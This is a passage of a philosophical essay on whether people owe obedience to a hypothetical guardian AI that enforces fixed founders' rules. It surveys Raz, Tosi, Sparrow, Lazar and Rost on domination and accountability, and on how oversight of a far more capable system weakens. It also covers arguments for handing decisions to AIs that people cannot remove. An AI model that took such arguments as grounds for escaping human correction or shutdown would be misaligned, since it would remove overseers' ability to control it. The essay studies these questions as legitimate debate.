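Wolff argues that such a duty is impossible. He thinks our primary obligation is to be autonomous, which he describes as "the refusal to be ruled", so nobody can accept another's right to command without violating it. The only exception he allows is a direct democracy in which everyone agrees to every law. A political order in which a guardian enforces the rules of people long dead is very far from that. But Wolff's argument proves too much, because if autonomy rules out political authority, it also seems to rule out promises and contracts, which limit what a person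 may decide later. Simmons, who agrees that most people have no duty to obey, calls Wolff's argument a failed attempt.

Simmons takes a more modest route, examining the theories one at a time and finding that each fails for most people. He concludes that only those who have explicitly committed themselves, perhaps by swearing an oath, have anything like a general duty to obey. He thinks this removes any strong moral presumption in favour of obedience but doesn't oblige anyone to resist or overthrow the state. People must still ask of each law whether they have some other reason to do what it requires.

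Critics disagree about whether philosophical anarchism is harmless or dangerous. Chaim Gans thinks its radicalism is only apparent, while Thomas Senor thinks it is a real threat to political order. It could hardly be a threat if protection came from a self-sufficient guardian, since that protection would continue even if everyone became a philosophical anarchist. The worry is more serious if protection depends on shared restraint. Most people could keep all the rules that matter without believing in a duty to obey, but only if they could tell which rules those were.

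### One forbidden experiment and one pointless rule

Suppose the biologist wants to make a virus spread more easily so that she can study how that happens. Her laboratory is careful, and the chance of an escape is 1 in 10,000. The guardian would contain 999 escapes out of 1,000, but one that it failed to contain would kill 80 million people, one per cent of a population of eight billion. The experiment therefore causes eight deaths on average, although it raises each person's risk of death by only one in a billion. A breach can thus be seriously wrong even if it has no noticeable effect on anyone's risk. The philosophical anarchist can condemn it as easily as anyone else, because it is wrong on the ground that it endangers people.

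The biologist might reply that her research could save thousands of lives. If she has no duty to obey, she may have to weigh those lives against the eight, which is a real drawback of the anarchist's position. She badly wants to run the experiment, so she is likely to be too optimistic about it. If ten laboratories consider the same experiment separately and each may act on its own estimate, the most optimistic of them will decide for everyone, which gives her a strong reason to let someone else judge.

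Under Raz's "service conception" of authority, this reason can give the guardian a kind of authority without debt or agreement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains that, on this view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. The biologist already has a reason not to cause a plague. If she would avoid causing one more reliably by following the guardian's bans than by trusting her own judgement, she should follow the bans even when she can't see their point. This authority would cover only the dangers that the guardian judges better than she does, which fits Raz's view that real authority is piecemeal.

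She needs some way to check that the guardian's judgement is better. A generation without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because it is almost as likely without the guardian as with it. For simplicity, the test case's figures can be treated as the chance that any catastrophe happens during an 80-year life, which is 20 in 100 without the guardian and 1 in 100 with it. The chance of getting through 25 years without a catastrophe is then about 93 in 100 without the guardian and more than 99 in 100 with it. Records of the dangerous projects the guardian had stopped would be better evidence, provided that independent scientists could examine them.

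In the pointless-rule case, every household must register its microscopes each January. The register was useful when the guardian could not find laboratories by itself. Now the guardian finds them within an hour and never consults the register, but the founders made the rule impossible to repeal. Registering takes each household two hours, so two billion households spend four billion hours on it every year.

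Before ignoring this rule, a careful anarchist would check whether the fire service now relies on the register, whether missing entries still trigger inspections that keep the guardian from places that need them more, and whether her neighbours would follow her example and then drop a rule that does protect people. If none of this is true, her only reason to register is to avoid the fine. Rawls's natural duty might add a slight reason to comply with a generally just institution, but an institution is less just if it wastes four billion hours a year and can't stop.

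The chemist's safe experiment falls between these cases. The ban is evidence of danger, and she should take it seriously until she has better evidence. Even then, if checking her work would use up inspections the guardian needs elsewhere, she has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on fair play.

### Stopping people who have no duty to obey

Whether the guardian may stop the biologist is a separate question from whether she must obey it. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, divides a state's authority over its subjects into four rights: a claim to their obedience, a liberty to enforce its directives, a power to change their rights and duties, and an immunity that prevents them from cancelling these rights except by the proper procedure. If a state has a liberty to enforce a rule, the people subject to enforcement have no claim against being made to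 comply. Tosi adds that other people must not interfere with the enforcement.

Tosi argues that fair play can establish all four. He thinks that if members owe it to one another to submit to a scheme's rules, they must also submit to rules that give some members special powers. Suppose neighbours who share a well let one of them choose who will carry out emergency repairs. If he chooses fairly, the person he picks has a duty to do the work. A state's rules can similarly give some people the power to punish. A criminal has taken more liberty than the people who kept the rules, and punishing him restores the balance. Tosi admits that fairness can't settle how severe the punishment should be. The law against murder hardly burdens most people, so murder would be a minor offence if unfairness were all that was wrong with it.

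Tosi derives both the right to obedience and the right to enforce from the members' claim on one another, so if fair play fails for the biologist, it gives the guardian neither right against her. But if we separate the two rights, we can look for another basis for enforcement. The biologist has no claim to be left alone while she exposes other people to a risk that kills eight of them on average, so the guardian may stop her for the same reason a bystander may take a drunk driver's keys. A friend who hid her equipment from the inspectors would also be doing wrong. This reasoning does not, however, give the guardian a right to fine people over their microscopes.

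The power to change people's duties is harder to replace. William Edmundson imagines a state that orders drivers to go no faster than 55 miles per hour, but they all settle on 65. He thinks fairness would then require driving at 65, so the order by itself has created no duty. Even if drivers had settled on 55, their practice would have created the duty and the order would only have prompted it. Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, replies that Edmundson considers the order in isolation. A state also has rules about who may make rules, and people who benefit fairly from the whole scheme owe it to one another to submit to those rules too. On his view, an official with the proper authority can create a duty just by announcing it.

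Without fair play or consent, the guardian is in roughly the position Edmundson describes. Suppose it can inspect only half the world's laboratories in a day, and it asks odd-numbered laboratories to open on Mondays and even-numbered ones on Tuesdays. Once most laboratories do this, a descendant who opens hers on the wrong day wastes an inspection that might have found something deadly. The announcement gives her a reason to comply only because it has changed what other people do.

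### A friendly master

The guardian still has considerable power over people who have no general duty to obey it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that good protection is not enough to justify that power. He starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much of the work on superintelligence tries to make sure that such computers would treat us well, but Sparrow thinks we would still be their pets.

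His argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in her choices without having to take account of her interests as she sees them, even if it never does interfere. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying in a good mood. Government is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge what it does and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

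Sparrow argues that even if an AI asks people what they want and then does it, they still depend on its goodwill if they can't stop it when they are unconvinced. He doesn't think an AI that will never want to harm anyone is enough either, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. The design would have to make it impossible for the AI ever to want this. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he worries that fixed motives would increase the danger if the machine's idea of our interests drifted away from our own.

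The founders' guardian comes closer to this last case than most imagined AIs, because its designers have tied it to a constitution. If that works, descendants depend on the decisions of founders who are dead and cannot hear complaints, rather than on the guardian's discretion. This would replace one kind of domination with another, unless the descendants could amend the constitution.

It is less clear how much domination should weigh against 19 points of safety. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, though he wants us to recognise this as a threat and not a promise. He mainly argues that people should reconsider building superintelligence at all, which comes too late for the descendants. If their ruler dominates them, they have good reason to want a different one, but they still shouldn't damage the protections everyone depends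 on.

### Good results and the right to rule

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is concerned with the risk of wrongful interference. He rejects Pettit's demand that nobody even be able to interfere with us, because he thinks eliminating that possibility is neither achievable nor desirable. He also writes about existing systems, such as the algorithms that inform bail decisions or determine what people see online. He still concludes that good results don't give anyone the right to govern.

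Lazar asks what power is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. Protecting people from catastrophe is an excellent purpose. But power should also be used within limits and under known rules, and people should be able to challenge decisions and replace those who make them. Those who hold power should be authorised by the people they govern, through democratic processes. Lazar thinks a wise and benign dictator fails this last test, and that the dictator's subjects have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator.

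Lazar accepts that a patient would rather have a treatment that works than one her doctor can explain, but he points out that doctors can test treatments in trials, that patients often have grounds to trust them, and that both want the patient to recover. Nobody could run a trial of a planet-wide guardian, because there is only one planet. He doesn't think consent can make up for this. Agreeing to a digital service often affects people who never agreed, and consent doesn't count for much when the only alternative is to give up the digital world. Both problems would be worse under a guardian, because people could escape it only by leaving Earth.

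Like consent, authorisation has to be current and open to withdrawal. On this view, a vote by the founders would not authorise the guardian to govern people born a century later. Descendants who could vote every ten years to keep the guardian, change its rules or switch it off would be in a much better position, though giving them a real choice would make the guardian less certain to last.

Lazar allows that a good enough end could make power permissible overall even when its holder lacks proper authority, if nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable. If nothing else could bring the risk below 20 in 100, the guardian might be permissible as it stands. But the case for it would be far weaker if a treaty could bring the risk down to 3 in 100, because the guardian's extra 2 points of safety would then have to justify putting everyone under a ruler they couldn't remove.

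In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost tests a more accountable system than the founders' guardian. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate, such as monitoring existential risks. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must reauthorise it periodically. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He asks whether it satisfies six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails.

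Rost finds structural failures on four of the six, meaning failures that any version of the arrangement would share. He thinks better institutions might fix two of them. Independent reviewers might stop the system's mandate from spreading, and several AIs that check one another might remove the single point of failure. He thinks the other two failures, in legitimacy and non-domination, would require new political theory. People can't judge reasons they can't follow, and a formal right to override the system means little if they can't tell when to use it. In his view, the problems of accountability and correction depend more on present technical limits.

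He uses a comparison with central banks to explain why the failures would happen together. A bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators with economists on their staff can still question its officials, check whether inflation is on target, and replace the people in charge. When one safeguard is weak, the others still work. With a system far more capable than its overseers, all the safeguards depend on people's ability to evaluate it, so they weaken together.

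Rost gives two answers to the suspicion that he chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail. The first is that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that anything much cleverer than people could pass them. In his second and better answer, he accepts that a failure may reveal a limit of the theory instead of a fault in the system, and he asks which it is in each case.

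People's beliefs about whether an authority is rightful also have practical effects. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls these beliefs "legitimacy" and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media platforms gave many more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Such a crisis would be unpleasant for a self-sufficient guardian but could be fatal for a shared-restraint guardian, because people who stopped believing in it might stop keeping the rules that keep them alive. The founders would therefore have reason to care about public trust, but that trust would not prove a duty to obey.

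None of these writers on AI uses fair play to defend or attack rule by machines. Sparrow argues from freedom, Lazar from democratic authorisation, and Rost from several theories of good government. So anyone who tells descendants that fairness requires obedience is extending an argument about human societies to a case that Hart and Rawls never considered.

### Could people live freely under a good emperor?

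Some writers are more optimistic about unaccountable rule. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The essay is a personal guest post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. One commenter distinguished control over one's own life from control over society's biggest decisions. Most people already lack the second, the commenter wrote, and could plausibly live freer lives than we do today under "a benevolent Emperor Claudius". Another commenter noted that each person's influence on the government of a large democracy is close to zero anyway.

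This is partly right. The baker may care much more about running her shop and bringing up her children than about her one vote among billions, and the guardian would leave her free to do both while making her much safer. But considering only her own vote misses part of what elections do for her. Although her vote almost never removes a bad government, she is safer because a hundred million voters together can remove one, which they could not do under the guardian.

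Nero succeeded Claudius. A guardian AI would not die and leave the empire to someone worse, but other comments at Forethought raised an equivalent danger, that whoever could rewrite the AI's values would capture every institution it controlled. Another reader quoted the *Chuang Tzu*, an old Chinese text, on a marsh pheasant that walks ten steps for each bite of food and would still rather not live in a cage where people treated it like a king.

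Even if the essay is persuasive, it does not defend the founders' guardian, because the AIs it recommends would change their values as they reflected, whereas the founders designed the guardian to keep its values fixed. In a podcast for Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued that locking in current human values would be a cosmic catastrophe. He and the host, Fin Moorhouse, also discussed whether people should be able to take back control after a handover. If the descendants could do that, they could try living under the good emperor and dismiss him if they had misjudged him. Otherwise, they have to trust that the founders chose well for everyone who would ever live under the guardian.
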